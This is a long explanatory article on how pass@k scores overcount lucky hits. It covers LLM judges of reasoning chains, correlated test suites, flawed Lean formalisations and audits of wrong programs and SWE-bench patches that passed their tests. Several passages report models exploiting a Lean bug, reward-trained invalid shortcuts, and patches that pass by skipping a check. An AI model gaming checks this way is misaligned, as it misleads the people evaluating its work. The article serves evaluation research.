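| AIME 2024 | RL-trained | 50.9% | 29.8% | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 3.6% | 1.8% | 76.7% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2025 | RL-trained | 36.0% | 29.9% | 86.7% | 76.7% |

At K = 1,024, the RL-trained model leads the base model on both metrics, but its lead is much larger after judging. On AIME 2025, the RL-trained model solved 26 problems and the base model 23. After judging, the counts were 23 and 9. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained model's lead grew from one problem to eight.

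Most of the base model's losses were on problems that it rarely got right. Across the two AIME sets, it got 35 problems right at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts, and the judge found a valid chain for 12 of them. On AIME 2024 alone, the judge found one for 7 of 17. Yue and colleagues read the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's chains on their filtered set and found a valid one for 5 of 6 problems, but that set is too small to show a clear disagreement.

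*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found, from a reading of a random sample of outputs, that valid reasoning supported most correct answers, especially at larger k. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can be true. On AIME 2024, gpt-oss-120b accepted 64% of the base model's right answers, compared with 58% of the RL-trained model's, even though the base model lost far more problems. Most of the base model's right answers came from a few problems that it solved often.

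The two metrics agreed much more closely on other benchmarks. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and AMC23, a set from an easier American contest, the base model also found chains that the judge accepted, given enough attempts. Wen and colleagues suggest that these problems were easy for the model or had appeared in its training data. On the Minerva benchmark, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers, RLVR did not improve results under either metric.

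The AIME result also did not hold for a second pair of models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had learned from a stronger model's reasoning chains, and another team then trained it further with RLVR to produce Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. At large K, the two models scored similarly on AIME, even under CoT-Pass@K. The large gap in the first pair may therefore depend on starting from a base model that has not yet learned to write long, careful solutions.

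### How the judge's errors add up

As with human readers, a judge that checks more invalid chains is more likely to accept at least one. With a 5% false-accept rate, a judge that checks ten lucky hits has a 40% chance of accepting at least one. The next table shows how the three rules change this chance. It also assumes that a single verdict rejects 20% of valid chains and that errors are independent.

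| Rule | Invalid chain accepted | At least one of ten invalid chains accepted | Valid chain rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Any of three | 14% | 79% | 0.8% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 7% | 10% |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.1% | 49% |

In practice, the errors won't be independent. If a judge can't detect the flaw in a step, it may accept that step three times, and requiring unanimous approval then helps little.

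False accepts favour the model with more right answers. On one AIME 2025 problem, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted the reasoning behind four of the RL-trained model's 454 right answers and none of the base model's 26. If all these chains were invalid and the judge had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one, it would credit the RL-trained model with solving the problem 99% of the time and the base model 23% of the time. False rejects also tend to hurt the base model more, because it has fewer valid chains. A single false reject removes credit for the problem from a model with only one valid chain, while a model with a hundred will almost certainly keep credit.

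On AIME 2025, seven of the RL-trained model's 23 credited problems depend on five or fewer accepted chains, so removing them all would leave 16. The base model lost six problems on which it had only one right answer, and crediting all six would raise its count from 9 to 15. The lead would shrink to one problem only if every doubtful case went the base model's way, which seems unlikely. On one of the seven problems, for example, the judge accepted all four of the RL-trained model's right answers.

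### Short solutions and missing steps

A judge that treats missing steps as errors may reject a short solution that a mathematician would accept. Wen and colleagues give a borderline example in which the base model must find the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). It tries x = 1 and y = −1, gets 1/4 and declares this the maximum. The answer is right, but the judge rejects the solution because it never shows that no other values give a larger result. The earlier solution that found 8x² − 8x + 1 has the same gap.

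Short reasoning doesn't seem to explain most rejections. On the DAPO training problems, the RL-trained model's rejected chains had a median length of 3,995 tokens, compared with 2,266 for accepted ones. Harder problems probably account for some of this difference, since they need longer solutions and cause more errors.

Rejected chains can also contain useful reasoning. When the team fine-tuned the base model on chains from the RL-trained model, its pass@1 on AIME rose substantially, even when the judge had rejected all of those chains. The same training on the base model's own chains helped only a little. A rejected chain may therefore be mostly sound with a local error, but it scores zero under CoT-Pass@K, the same as a blind guess.

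Rewriting a solution before judging it could reduce false rejects. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) found that models verify formal proofs more easily than raw chains of thought. Its method had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, rewrite each of its solutions as a theorem with lemmas and a proof, and then look for errors. On one AIME problem, only one of 200 attempts reached the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. Without an answer key, the model gave the correct solution an average score of 0.98 and the solutions that answered 1 at most 0.36.

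But a judge that rewrites a solution may also repair it. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof by the model QwQ-32B that draws a conclusion from two facts but omits the rule connecting them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule. Repairs like this would lead a judge to accept the reasoning behind some answers that were correct only by luck.

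### A judge that recognises the answer

CoT-Pass@K uses the judge only on attempts with right answers. This information is not in the prompt, but a judge that can solve the problem will recognise that the answer is right and may then check the steps less carefully.

Giving the judge the answer key can also cause errors. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare responses with a reference answer, and one author reviewed disputed cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. In eight of nine cases without a boxed answer, the judge had wrongly credited a response that stopped before reaching a final answer, which is a different error from crediting a lucky hit.

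Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the metric's judging procedure in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* They took 720 solutions with correct answers from two small Qwen3.5 models, changed each in four ways, and submitted every version to three judges. The problems came from a Turkish olympiad, Portuguese school exams, and AIME 2026 in three languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted a solution under the majority-correct rule.

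| Change to the solution | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Final answer only | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Final answer, wherever it appears | 62% | 54% | 25% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference. Changing only the final answer made the two larger judges far stricter, but they accepted more solutions when the same wrong answer also appeared throughout the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mainly check whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. The original judge is weaker still, since it accepted most wrong answers.

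This is strong evidence that the judges miss small errors in long solutions, but weaker evidence that they miss the lucky hits in the AIME experiment. On the four competition sets, the solutions had median lengths of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, so one altered number may look like a typing error in an otherwise valid argument. The team did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number. Qwen2.5-32B's chains on the DAPO training problems were typically under 1,000 tokens, and its printed errors are much more obvious. But the RL-trained model's chains are longer and contain subtler errors, so the judge may overlook more of them, which would exaggerate that model's lead.

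Taşaltı and colleagues also argue that agreement between judges proves little, because two judges that both follow the final answer will agree for the wrong reason. That doesn't fully account for the agreement Wen and colleagues reported, because they compared verdicts only on chains with right answers. Judges that accepted every right answer would have given all of these chains the same verdict. But the majority verdicts of the original judge and gpt-oss-120b varied, with a correlation of 0.76 on the base model's chains and 0.66 on the RL-trained model's. The judges must have responded to something else in the chains, though it could have been careful presentation rather than valid reasoning.

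Other tests found similar weaknesses. Taşaltı and colleagues report that when Sun and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models solutions with right answers but invalid reasoning, the models passed up to half of them as flawless. If half of all lucky hits pass, a problem with five of them has a 97% chance of receiving credit. Mittal and Arike (2026) found that judges are much better at noticing that a chain contains an error than at locating it. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions with known faulty steps, models trained to score individual steps were poor at finding the faults.

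### The metric on newer models

Taşaltı and colleagues also compared how much CoT-Pass@K changes the scores of older and newer models. The older models were Qwen2.5, from the family in the original experiment, and the newer ones were Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models from 2026, all with 64 attempts per problem. On average, judging the reasoning lowered the older models' scores by 19.7 percentage points and the newer models' by 4.1. Four judges gave nearly the same average drop for the older models.

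This partly replicates the original finding, because many of Qwen2.5's right answers again failed the check. The audit does not test the claim about RLVR, because it did not include DAPO-Qwen-32B. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 lost about as much as the base versions.

The difference is smaller for newer models, perhaps because their reasoning is sounder or because their mistakes are harder for the judge to notice. The judge accepted 94.8% of the newer models' right answers and 61.6% of the older models', but these rates alone don't show which explanation is right. The newer models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest current models.

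The judge's token limit can also affect the score. When Gemma 4 judged the Qwen3.5 solutions to the competition problems, it ran out of tokens on 33% to 54% of its judgements, usually before giving a verdict. With thinking enabled, the average difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6, on the same solutions. An evaluator who overlooked the unfinished judgements could mistake the effect of the token limit for bad reasoning in the solutions.

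Judging also uses many output tokens. Three verdicts on one solution took 10,000 to 24,000 tokens, and using a single judge nearly doubled the evaluation's total output.

### Training with answer-only rewards

Wen and colleagues derive their theorem about GRPO, mentioned earlier, from the advantage of each attempt, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. As before, p_c is the chance of a valid chain, and α and β are the chances of a right answer after valid and invalid chains. For a large group, the average advantages are

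valid chains: (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ

invalid chains: −p_c(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for valid chains and negative for invalid ones. With p_c = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these averages are +1.46 and −0.36. An invalid chain that reaches the right answer by luck still receives +1.69, the same as a valid chain that reaches it. The average for invalid chains is negative only because most of them end in wrong answers.

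The theorem treats all invalid chains as one category, so training could still reinforce a particular kind that often reaches the right answer. If one rare invalid shortcut gives the right answer 90% of the time in this example, its average advantage is also +1.46, and training will make it more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not exceed β on some problems, in which case training could reinforce invalid reasoning. The theorem also requires a group containing both right and wrong answers, and it doesn't show that improvement on training problems will carry over to new ones.

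The AIME counts may include a case of such a habit. On one 2024 problem, the base model gave 150 right answers, and the judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted the reasoning for 53 of them. After training, the model gave 1,023 right answers, but the judge accepted the reasoning for only 127. If the judge is correct and every valid chain leads to the right answer, β rose from 10% to almost 100%, although the team expected it to fall. Alternatively, the judge may have rejected many chains that were valid but incomplete.

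Answer-only training also stops correcting such chains once every attempt in a group ends in the right answer, because all the rewards are equal. Wen and colleagues saw this when they repeated the DAPO training. After about 400 steps, the model answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time, but the judge accepted only about 70% of the chains on the median problem of this kind.

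## Why a full test suite is hard to pass by luck

If running a program settles whether it works, nobody has to judge the reasoning behind it. Yue and colleagues read reasoning chains but did not check the programs in a similar way, because they considered passing all the tests "nearly impossible to achieve by guesswork".

A guess on a numeric problem has to match only one answer, but a program has to give the right output for every input in the test suite. Contest problems usually include one or two example tests and keep the rest hidden from the model, so a program that only stores the example outputs will fail the hidden tests.

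### If the tests were independent

A program that answers a suite of 20 yes/no tests by coin flip passes all 20 with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Among 1,024 such programs, the chance that at least one passes the full suite is about 0.1%.

If each of t tests has m equally likely outputs, a guesser passes them all with probability 1/m^t. With 1,000 possible outputs per test, which is the number of possible answers to an AIME question, the chance of passing three tests is one in a billion.

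Short suites with few possible outputs protect much less. Eight yes/no tests, close to the HumanEval average, give a coin-flipper one chance in 256, and 1,024 attempts would then succeed 98% of the time. Some problems have even fewer tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, counted between 1 and 105 tests per HumanEval problem. (This is not the team that introduced G-Pass@k.)

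### One program answers every test

These calculations assume that passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the next. But the same program runs on every test, so the results can be correlated. A program that always prints "NO" passes every test whose answer is NO, so it passes any suite made up only of such tests.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a contest-programming system from DeepMind, keeps a validation or test problem only if it has at least five hidden or generated tests that produce at least two different outputs. This prevents a program from passing by always printing the same output, but a suite with 19 NO answers and one YES is still much easier to pass by luck than 20 coin flips would suggest. A program that prints YES with probability 0.05 on each input, and NO otherwise, passes with probability 0.95^19 × 0.05, or 1.9%,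 about 20,000 times the coin-flip chance.

Models rarely write programs that print random answers. They usually write something close to a solution, which handles ordinary inputs correctly but fails on unusual ones. A program that passes the first ordinary test is therefore very likely to pass the other ordinary tests.

### A nearly correct program

Liu and colleagues show a program of this kind, which ChatGPT wrote for a HumanEval problem. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, without repeats and in increasing order. The program finds the common elements and sorts them correctly, but then it converts the sorted list to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order, and returns the set's contents.

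| First list | Second list | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | empty | empty | empty |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The program passes the first three rows, which are HumanEval inputs. The fourth row, from the larger suite that Liu and colleagues built, exposes the fault.

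The usual version of Python orders a small set of whole numbers by their remainders after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in order, but 8 has remainder 0 and comes out before 1. A single test with 1 and 8 in common would catch the mistake, which any number of tests with common elements only from 0 to 7 would miss.

A lucky hit in code is typically a fairly ordinary mistake like this one, not a one-in-a-million accident.

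The same fault can also make the test result random. Brown and colleagues found two SWE-bench Lite tasks in which some of the model's fixes left a set unordered. The same fix passed the tests on some runs and failed on others, so rerunning the tests gave it another chance to pass.

### More tests, but not always more evidence

Test writers often create new tests by altering old ones. The AlphaCode team changed numbers by small random amounts and swapped characters in strings, then kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. This takes little work, but many altered tests cover the same case as the original. In the third row of the table, changing the 4 in the second list to a 5 still leaves 2 and 3 in common, so the faulty program still passes. Adding an 8 to the second list would make it fail.

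Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how much such overlap matters. His subject is the set of tests that a machine-learning model must pass before release, but the arithmetic also applies to programs. Each faulty candidate receives a score on each test,

S = √ρ θ + √(1 − ρ) ε

and passes the test if S exceeds a threshold. θ measures how well the candidate's fault escapes this kind of test, and it is the same for every test. ε is new random noise for each test. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between a candidate's scores on different tests.

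In Pollanen's model, each test misses 30% of faulty candidates. If 20 such tests are independent, a faulty candidate passes them all with probability 0.3^20, or about one in 29 billion. If the tests are correlated with ρ = 0.3, the probability rises to about one in 1,000. Most faulty candidates still have almost no chance of passing, but the few whose faults are hard to detect have a substantial chance. For example, a candidate with θ = 3, where θ measures how well its faults escape detection, passes each test about 91% of the time and all 20 about 15% of the time.

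A rougher method converts overlapping tests into an equivalent number of independent ones. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between the tests' detections of errors. With ρ = 0.1, 100 tests are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the equivalent number never exceeds ten, however many tests are added. If one test catches a wrong program 30% of the time, ten independent tests miss 2.8% of wrong programs, so by this method adding tests cannot bring the miss rate below 2.8%.

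The two models predict different results for very large suites. In Pollanen's, every faulty candidate has some chance of failing each test, so enough tests will catch nearly all of them. In Ma and colleagues' approximation, detection levels off below 100%. In their experiments with randomly generated inputs, detection did level off, with about 17% of wrong programs still passing 100 tests. Levelling off is the better description when the generator never produces the input that triggers a fault, as when it only uses numbers below 8 in the example above.

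One way to find redundant tests is to make a table of which known wrong programs fail which tests, with a row for each program and a column for each test. Two tests with identical columns catch the same programs, so one of them adds nothing. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) generalises this using the table's rank, the maximum number of linearly independent columns. That many tests with linearly independent columns can distinguish every pattern of failure in the table. But a test that is redundant for the known wrong programs may still catch a new one.

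Larger suites catch more errors in practice. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, scores fell for every model as the number of tests grew, including strong reasoning models such as o4-mini. Adding tests can never raise a score, and it lowers one only when some programs that passed the smaller suite fail the larger one.

### One scale for answers and programs

The false-accept rate f, the probability that a wrong attempt passes the check, puts both kinds of task on the same scale. If all k attempts at a problem are wrong, the pass@k formula gives the chance of at least one lucky hit as

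1 − (1 − f)^k

For a final-answer check, f is the guess rate β used earlier. For a test suite, it is the share of wrong programs that pass every test.

| False-accept rate | Lucky hit within 100 attempts | Lucky hit within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A suite that passes one wrong program in 1,000 is as easy to pass by luck as an AIME question is for someone guessing evenly among its 1,000 possible answers. Pollanen's 20 correlated tests pass wrong programs at about this rate. To keep the chance of a lucky pass below 5% in 1,024 attempts, the rate f at which the suite passes wrong programs must be below about one in 20,000. Confirming such a low rate directly would require running the suite on about 60,000 wrong programs and seeing it reject them all.

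Adding tests can only lower f or leave it unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), which defines the rate in the same way, reports that its mean fell from 8.27% to 2.11% after generated tests were added. But the new tests can be wrong or too strict, and then they reject correct programs.

#### Which wrong programs count

The value of f depends on which wrong programs are included. Almost any suite rejects a program that crashes at once, so f looks tiny if the collection is full of such programs. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, tests generated in the style of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, caught nearly 100% of a full collection of wrong programs but only just over half of a set selected to be hard to catch.

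For pass@k, the rate at which wrong programs pass the suite should be measured on the wrong programs the tested model writes for that problem, each counted as often as the model writes it. Human-written programs are an imperfect substitute. Ma and colleagues found that models' errors resembled one another while human errors were much more varied, and that suites built mainly from model-generated data missed more of the human errors. A rate measured on human submissions may therefore be too high for a model. It may also be too low if the suite misses a mistake the model makes often.

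Averaging f over problems can also mislead. Suppose the average is one in 1,000. If every problem has exactly that rate, a model that can solve none of them will still get credit for about 64% of them within 1,024 attempts. If instead the model's usual mistake passes half the time on one problem in 500, and no wrong program passes on the rest, the model gets credit for only 0.2%, nearly all of it within the first ten attempts. Real suites probably lie between these extremes, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Lucky passes on coding tasks may therefore depend less on the number of attempts than lucky numeric answers do.

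Some studies report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is a different quantity from f. As with lucky numeric answers, this share rises when correct attempts become rarer, even if the suite stays the same.

### Proof checkers

A test suite checks a program on a limited number of inputs, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many cases. Brown and colleagues included a proof-writing task with 130 MATH problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems translated into formal languages such as Lean. An attempt counted only if Lean accepted its proof. Some of the formal statements already contain the answer, so guessing the answer gains nothing. A model may still find a proof by trying steps more or less at random, but the proof is valid, so it is not a lucky hit.

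f is therefore close to zero for the statement as written in Lean. But Lean doesn't check whether that statement means the same as the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes several ways they can differ. A translation may leave out part of the question, which makes it easier. It may also contain contradictory assumptions, from which the model can prove any conclusion without doing any of the intended mathematics. In an early version of one CombiBench problem, the condition that a number was the smallest of its kind was impossible to satisfy. Lean's arithmetic can also change a problem's meaning, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0.

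Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and 398 of them came with machine-checked evidence of a fault. Many of the variants contain the same problems, so these counts don't give an error rate.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found differences between the formal and original statements for more than half of miniF2F's 488 problems. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written, and others were much too easy. In one experiment on the test half of the benchmark, a translation model and a proving model together produced accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems. Without credit for statements that were far simpler than the original, the score was 49.2%. On a version with corrected statements, the scores before and after the same adjustment were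 much closer, at 74.2% and 69.7%.

Unlike lucky guesses, these errors affect every attempt at a problem. One attempt may be enough to prove a statement that is too easy, while no number of attempts will prove a false one. Drawing fewer samples fixes neither error, so someone has to compare the statement with the original problem.

The risk from faults in the checking software does grow with the number of attempts. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a properly checked proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, one of them in miniF2F. Once a model has found such a bug, reinforcement learning could reward exploiting it and so make the exploit more common.

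## Audits of programs that pass their tests

Researchers have audited real test suites by reading the programs that passed or running more tests on them. These audits usually measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which depends on the model as well as the suite.

### Contest problems before and after more tests

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes an audit of this kind, which the AlphaCode team carried out in 2022 while building CodeContests, a set of contest problems. For each of several problem sets, including an older collection of coding problems called APPS, the team picked 50 random problems that a one-billion-parameter model had solved and read one accepted program for each.

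| Problem set | Tests per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

In CodeContests, the number of wrong programs fell from 31 of 50 to 2 of 50. With only 50 programs, the 95% interval for the final rate is 0.5% to 14%. The extra tests account for only part of the improvement, because the team also dropped problems whose test suites were still weak.

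The rates for different problem sets are not directly comparable, because more attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass. The model made 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem. The final CodeContests rate is low despite the much larger number of attempts.

Slow programs remained common in the final version, where 42% of the accepted programs gave correct answers but would have exceeded the contest's limits. Codeforces, which supplied the evaluation problems, doesn't show full tests longer than about 400 characters, so the team lacked many of the long inputs that expose slow programs. Altering short inputs mostly produces other short inputs.

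AlphaCode's main score limits luck in another way. The system may sample a million programs, but it must choose only ten to submit, without seeing the hidden tests. If a test suite accepts 1% of wrong programs, ten wrong submissions have about a 10% chance of including one that passes, while a million would almost certainly include one.

Later projects generate tests to target particular mistakes. *AutoCode* (2025) combines every possible small input, very large random inputs, and inputs designed to defeat common shortcuts such as greedy algorithms. A greedy algorithm takes the best-looking option at each step without revisiting earlier choices. The small inputs catch mishandled special cases, and the large ones catch slow programs and numbers that overflow their storage.

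Automatically generated tests still miss some errors. *AetherCode* (2025) found that its generated tests accepted some of the wrong solutions it had collected, so it recruited 67 competitive programmers to write tests that those solutions would fail. Reviewers who had each won at least three gold medals in the International Collegiate Programming Contest then checked the suites. A suite built this way can reject every wrong solution in the collection, but it may still accept a model's program whose mistake appears in none of them.

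### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per problem to 764.1. Their average for the original is higher than the AlphaCode team's because it includes four problems with about a hundred random checks each. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem, then automatically altered these to make about a thousand more. A program passes the extended suite, HumanEval+, only if its output matches a reference solution's on every input.

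The table shows results for five of the 26 models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier.

| Model | pass@1, original | pass@1, extended | pass@100, original | pass@100, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.4% | 62.5% | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 52.0% | 43.1% | 95.0% | 89.4% |
| StarCoder-15B | 32.2% | 27.8% | 84.2% | 75.4% |
| CodeGen-2B | 18.4% | 15.1% | 66.8% | 55.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10.9% | 10.3% | 42.3% | 35.0% |

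Under the extended tests, the scores of the two strongest models in the table fall more at pass@1 than at pass@100, while those of the three weakest fall more at pass@100. With 100 attempts, ChatGPT usually writes at least one correct program, so its wrong ones no longer affect the score. CodeGen-2B often writes only wrong ones, and about a sixth of the problems it seemed to solve within 100 attempts no longer count as solved.

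About 10% of ChatGPT's accepted attempts and about 18% of CodeGen-2B's fail the extended tests. The AlphaCode team found a higher rate for HumanEval, 30%, but measured it differently. The team read one program per solved problem, so a problem with two accepted programs counted as much as one with two hundred. Its readers could also notice mistakes that even 764 tests would miss.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. With one attempt per problem, always choosing the most likely token, GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original suite and 76.2% on the full extended suite. Liu and colleagues then selected smaller suites from the extended tests. One averaged 11.3 tests per problem and ran every branch of the reference program that the full suite ran, but GPT-4 still scored 86.0% on it. Another averaged 13.8 tests per problem, chosen because they had caught wrong programs by other models,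 and GPT-4's score fell to 78.7%. A test can run a faulty line of code and still miss the fault if the input doesn't make it change the output.

Better tests can also change how models rank, although some of the shifts are small. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT tied at 73.2% on the original tests, but WizardCoder led by 64.6% to 63.4% on the extended ones, a difference of two problems out of 164.

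### What more attempts can gain when tests are imperfect

pass@k asks whether any attempt passes, but a programmer needs one program to use. The simplest method is to keep sampling until a program passes the available tests and then use it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied how often the resulting program is correct.

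Suppose that on each attempt a model writes a correct program with probability v and a wrong program that passes with probability l. If the suite accepts every correct program, the first accepted program is correct with probability

v / (v + l)

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making more attempts raises the chance that some program passes but doesn't make the accepted program more likely to be correct. If v is 2% and l is 1%, enough attempts will almost certainly produce a program that passes, but it will be wrong one time in three.

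Averaging this ratio over a benchmark's tasks gives the highest accuracy the method can reach. If a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is above that limit, the weaker model can't catch up by resampling, even if its attempts cost nothing.

#### Measuring the limit

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on HumanEval and on MBPP, a larger set of basic Python tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to decide which of those were correct. They had at least 200 samples per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, from models including GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families.

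On both benchmarks, models with lower single-attempt accuracy also had lower limits, and the relationship was nearly linear. Many weaker models had limits below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. The team suspects that weaker models understand the tasks less well and therefore write more fragile programs.

However, this pattern can appear even when weaker models don't make more deceptive mistakes. If l is 2% for both models, a model with v = 50% has a limit of 96%, and a model with v = 5% has a limit of 71%. The weaker model does worse only because it produces fewer correct programs for the same number of lucky hits.

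Poor test suites caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. The difference between strong and weak models was larger on these tasks than overall.

The printed examples of false accepts contain familiar mistakes. In one task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B also converts each number to an integer, turning 2.5 into 2, but it passes because the original tests contain only integers. Another program sorts number words such as "three" and "one" correctly but drops repeated words.

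Some of the other examples are less clearly wrong. One MBPP task asks for all words of at least four characters in a string. GPT-3.5's program splits the text at spaces, so when a sentence ends in "long", it returns "long." with the full stop. It appears to fail the extended test only because the expected answer contains "long" without the full stop. The task doesn't say how to treat punctuation, so a reader could reasonably accept the program.

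#### Why later attempts are riskier

The risk of accepting a wrong program rises over repeated attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, because the tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be harder.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which every task is either easy or hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they use 58% easy tasks and 42% hard ones. Each attempt is correct with probability 0.87 on an easy task and 0.13 on a hard one. The test suite accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, whether the task is easy or hard.

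An attempt at an easy task therefore fails the suite with probability 0.75 × 0.13 = 0.0975, and an attempt at a hard task with probability 0.75 × 0.87 = 0.6525. After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to

(0.42 × 0.6525) / (0.42 × 0.6525 + 0.58 × 0.0975) = 83%

After two rejections, it is 97%. The next table tracks the same values over more attempts, assuming the programmer stops at the first accepted program.

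| Attempts allowed | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

Unlimited attempts raise the apparent success rate from 67% to 100%, but the true success rate rises only from 56% to 72%. Slightly more than half of the apparent gain comes from wrong programs that pass the tests.

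Whether extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a correct program has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −1, the second attempt is worthwhile because it adds 8.5 percentage points of correct programs and 6.1 of wrong ones. The third adds 2.8 points of correct programs and 3.9 of wrong ones, so the programmer should stop after two. If a wrong program has a value of −2, one attempt is best, and if it has a value of −10, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

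The team found similar results with actual samples from two Llama 3.1 and two Code Llama models. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. The risk rose quickly with more attempts for some models and slowly for others, including Code Llama. The team could not explain the difference.

#### Ways around the limit

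The limit applies to a programmer who takes the first program that passes. In the earlier example, with v at 2% and l at 1%, 1,000 attempts will produce about 20 correct programs and 10 wrong ones that pass. Comparing the outputs of these programs can help identify a correct one. AlphaCode runs its accepted programs on additional inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and submits one from the largest group first. This works because correct programs should all agree while wrong ones can differ in many ways, unless one particular mistake is more common than the correct solution.

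Better tests also raise the limit. On hard tasks in the two-task model, reducing the false-accept rate from 25% to 0.1% would raise the share of accepted programs that are correct from 37% to 99%. But the more rarely a model solves a task, the stricter the test suite needs to be. If the model solves a task only once in a thousand attempts, a suite with a 0.1% false-accept rate would accept about as many wrong programs as correct ones.

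### Accepted patches in real software projects

In SWE-bench and its subset SWE-bench Lite, a model fixes a reported fault by writing a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The tests come from the pull request, the package of changes in which human developers fixed the same fault. Developers usually write these tests to check their own fix, not every possible alternative.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, audited patches by three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers had checked. The benchmark's evaluator runs only the test files that the developers changed in the pull request. When the team ran all of each project's existing test files, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

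They then used a language model to write tests that give different results for the agent's patch and the developers' patch. The model found such tests for 29.6% of accepted patches. A different result doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong, since the bug report may allow both behaviours, so the team examined 77 of these patches by hand. They found that 22 were certainly incorrect (28.6%, 95% interval about 19% to 40%).

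One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When automatic evaluation was off, the library mistakenly gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point. The agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates in this setting, while the developers corrected the check. In a new test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate, the developers' version rejects the point but the agent's version accepts it.

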